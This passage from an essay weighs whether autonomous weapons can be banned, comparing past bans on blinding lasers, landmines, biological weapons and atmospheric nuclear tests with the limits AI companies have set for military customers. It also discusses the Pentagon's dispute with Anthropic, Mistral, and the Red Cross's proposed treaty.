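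China's position is harder to classify. In a 2018 paper it supported a ban but defined the forbidden weapon very narrowly. Among other things, the weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and able to expand its abilities beyond what people expected. In 2022 China drew a similar line between "unacceptable" and acceptable autonomous weapons. Hardly any army would want a weapon that met this definition, so China could endorse such a ban without giving up anything it is likely to build.

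Companies have no vote in Geneva, but founders have tried to influence the talks. Hassabis and Musk signed an open letter in 2015 that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Two years later, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies, including Musk and Suleyman, wrote to the convention's members and asked them to prevent an arms race. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had already won contracts to launch satellites for the US Air Force, but a ban on autonomous weapons would not have taken that work away. The account of the November conference in the Los Angeles Times describes diplomats, the Red Cross and campaigners pressing for a treaty, but no AI companies. One of the campaigners is Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute ran the 2018 pledge.

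In March, Human Rights Watch called the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits a sign that the Pentagon would not uphold meaningful safeguards, and urged the governments then meeting in Geneva to push back. There is little evidence that this affected the American delegation. Other delegations may still find the company's example useful, because they can ask a government that calls a limit unworkable why one of its own suppliers offered to work under it.

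Supporters of a treaty could also avoid the consensus rule by negotiating outside the convention. Business Standard reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider this option. Campaigners against landmines took the same course thirty years ago.

### Lasers, mines, germs and nuclear tests

In October 1995 the same convention banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban came before any army had used them widely, though the Pentagon was developing several systems and a Chinese company had advertised one. The Red Cross and other campaigners made deliberate blinding seem barbaric, and the Pentagon changed its policy a few weeks before the vote. Armies lost little, because the ban still allowed the lasers they cared about, such as rangefinders and target markers. The United States, Russia and China all joined the ban.

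The landmine campaign is the closest precedent for a supplier's refusal. In the 1990s campaigners traced American parts in antipersonnel mines and wrote to 47 companies. Seventeen, led by the electronics firm Motorola, agreed to stay out of the mine business, while several large defense contractors refused. Like AI models, many of the parts were general-purpose goods that could end up in almost anything. However, mines were a tiny share of Motorola's sales, and no defense secretary threatened to blacklist it. The companies that agreed added to the stigma against mines, but it took governments to ban them. When the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only weak limits in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write a treaty without the rest. In December 1997, 122 states signed it, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

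Scientists who tried to change nuclear weapons policy had mixed results. In 1945 several of those who had built the atomic bomb tried to persuade the government not to drop it on a city without warning, and failed. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against nuclear tests signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Five years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere. Public alarm about fallout helped bring about the ban, as did the ability of both superpowers to detect such tests from abroad and continue testing underground.

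The biologist Matthew Meselson had more direct influence on biological weapons. He argued to officials, including Henry Kissinger, that germ weapons added little to an arsenal that already held nuclear ones, and that they might one day let poor countries threaten rich ones. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banned them in 1972. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history.

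| | What the rule forbids | Value to armies | How outsiders can check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | A type of device | Low | With difficulty | The major powers joined |
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | A type of device | Moderate | Victims, mined land, reports on stockpiles | Most states joined, but not the three largest powers |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Germs and toxins used as weapons | Low beside nuclear weapons | No inspections | Nearly all states joined, and one superpower cheated |
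| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | An explosion | High, but underground tests remained legal | Detection from abroad | The superpowers complied |
| Fully autonomous weapons | A way of running software | High and rising | No reliable method yet | Talks until 2028 |

None of the successful bans needed every advantage. The ban on blinding lasers had no inspectors, and atmospheric nuclear tests had plenty of military value. But in each case the major powers could either do without what they banned or detect cheating. Neither is true of fully autonomous weapons. An army whose radio links are jammed has a strong reason to want a drone that needs no operator. And a drone that waits for a human to approve a strike looks exactly like one that doesn't. A software update can turn one into the other on the morning of an attack, so an inspector would learn very little by examining it the day before.

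Countries can also abandon a military rule when the threats they face change. Several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, according to ThePrint.

Human control over nuclear launch is the AI rule that most resembles the rules that have succeeded. No government gains much from letting a machine start a nuclear war, and each would like its rivals to refrain too. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding and nobody can verify compliance, but both sides have a reason to keep to it.

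### Suppliers that no Pentagon contract reaches

The terms that American companies negotiate with the Pentagon do not bind suppliers in other countries. Mistral lets its military customers decide how to use its technology, so the only limits are those in French, Singaporean or Luxembourg law. European regulation adds little, because the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. Belgium, Ireland and Austria can therefore ask for a treaty in Geneva while Mistral, a leading European supplier, sells without restrictions of its own. The two positions are compatible if one thinks, as Arthur Mensch does, that governments should make the rules, but until they do, the decision stays with the customer.

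A Chinese founder has fewer choices than Amodei had. Chinese law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, and a Chinese court is unlikely to rule that a ministry punished a company for its opinions. The Chinese military also does not need an American company's consent to use its technology. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama, an open model whose licence at the time prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not recall the model.

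In October 2022 six makers of general-purpose robots, including Boston Dynamics, the Swiss firm ANYbotics and the Chinese firm Unitree, pledged not to arm their products or help others to do so. In 2024 Chinese soldiers on exercise in Cambodia displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back. It looked like a Unitree machine, though the company has denied selling to the military. If the robot was Unitree's and the denial is true, somebody bought it and added the gun. A pledge can keep a company from making weapons, but it can do little to stop buyers from arming a robot that anyone may buy.

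These cases let the Pentagon argue that if Chinese forces can use any model they like, a limit that binds only American suppliers restrains only one side. That argument works against limits that would weaken American forces in a fight with China, but not against a ban on surveilling Americans, which would have no such effect.

Armed groups are even less likely to be bound by a company's contract. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could spread to such groups and to criminal organisations unless states prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A prohibition would not stop a determined gang, but it could reduce the supply of finished weapons that gangs could buy or steal.

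### Whose rules they would be

Some critics think companies should not make rules of war at all. The argument from democratic authority is stronger here, because a norm affects people far beyond the country whose voters might have a say. Panamanians, for example, elected neither Amodei nor Hegseth, but Panama would at least have a seat at a treaty conference.

Private people have nevertheless first proposed many of the rules that governments later adopted. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw the wounded left on the battlefield of Solferino in 1859. He proposed that armies treat medical workers as neutral, and governments agreed in the first Geneva Convention in 1864. Dunant had no authority over any army, but he didn't need any to make a proposal. A founder who publishes a limit and asks Congress to adopt or reject it is in much the same position. A founder goes further by building the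 limit into a model that an army already depends on and then declining to discuss it. Anthropic told the Pentagon about its limits from the start, which counts in its favour.

Other critics accept that companies may propose limits but think the surveillance limits of OpenAI and Anthropic are too narrow, because they leave out foreigners abroad. If every army adopted the same limits for its own citizens, each could still use AI to watch other countries' citizens. Two allies could watch each other's citizens and exchange the results. An international norm would have to protect civilians regardless of nationality.

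The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes a stricter rule on autonomous weapons than any of the companies do. It wants a treaty to prohibit those that target people directly and to restrict the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bridge or a lorry becomes a military object only through how people use it, which is harder for software to determine. Unlike Amodei's limit, the ban on targeting people would still apply once models became reliable.

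Even the Red Cross's rule would not cover what has probably been the most important use of AI so far, in which a model generates hundreds of potential targets and an officer approves them. A narrow rule could also make everything outside it look approved, and a general asked about a bombed school could defend the strike by saying that a human approved it.
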